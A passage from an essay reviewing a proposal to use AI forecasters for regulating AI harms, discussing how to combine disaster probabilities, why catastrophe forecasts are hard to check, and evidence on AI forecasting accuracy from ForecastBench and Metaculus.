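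He is less careful about combining risks. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate probabilities. If three independent disasters each had a 4% chance, the headline figure would be 4%, although the chance of at least one would be about 11.5%. The most probable disaster also may not be the worst. Officials could avoid both problems by setting a level for each disaster and another for the total expected loss, which would require them to state their value weights.

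The main weakness is extrapolating from frequent events to disasters. A machine that predicts release dates well may predict epidemics badly, and its forecasts of disaster would take far too long to check. If it gave each of four companies a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, rejecting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 company-years without a disaster, or 75 years, even if we treat every company and year as independent. A successful pause would make checking even harder by preventing the events that could have shown the forecast to be right.

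Abaluck recognises that forecasts of what will happen on the current path don't show which policy would help. He thinks they can show that some action is needed, which seems right. A regulator would still need a separate forecast for each policy it was considering, such as a pause or stronger safeguards, and it would see the outcome of only the policy it adopted.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

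In June 2026, Abaluck judged the best AI models about as accurate as the median member of the public in past forecasting tests and still worse than superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap with superforecasters had probably closed. ForecastBench, the Institute's continually updated test, combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked slightly above them on the market questions.

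The Institute itself warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was relying on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.)

A more awkward problem for forecasting harm is that participants could see the current market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price the forecasters had been shown. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none was significantly more accurate, including those of Cassi AI and the superforecasters. On a scale where always answering "50%" scores 50, the Institute's own baseline models scored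 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, though they lack the research tools of the best systems. There is no market price for how many friends a new chatbot's users will lose, so evaluators need forecasters who are accurate without one.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four quarterly contests that the forecasting website Metaculus held between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one of the leads was not statistically significant. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, says that AI systems can no longer be dismissed but calls tournaments like this "exhibition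 results" rather than stringent head-to-head tests.

Very little of this concerns harm from AI. Some ForecastBench questions use a database of armed conflicts, so they are about harm in a sense, but they don't ask the conditional question of what would happen to people if a company released a particular system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The article also says that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Nobody has shown that AI forecasters are accurate over decades.

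It would be better to test AI forecasters on harms like the loss of friends than on catastrophes. The experiment in which people like Ana and people like Ben forecast a new chatbot trial could also include AI forecasters, which would have no market price to copy. Each trial takes weeks or months and measures several outcomes, so a few dozen trials would give hundreds of scores, although outcomes from the same trial wouldn't be independent.
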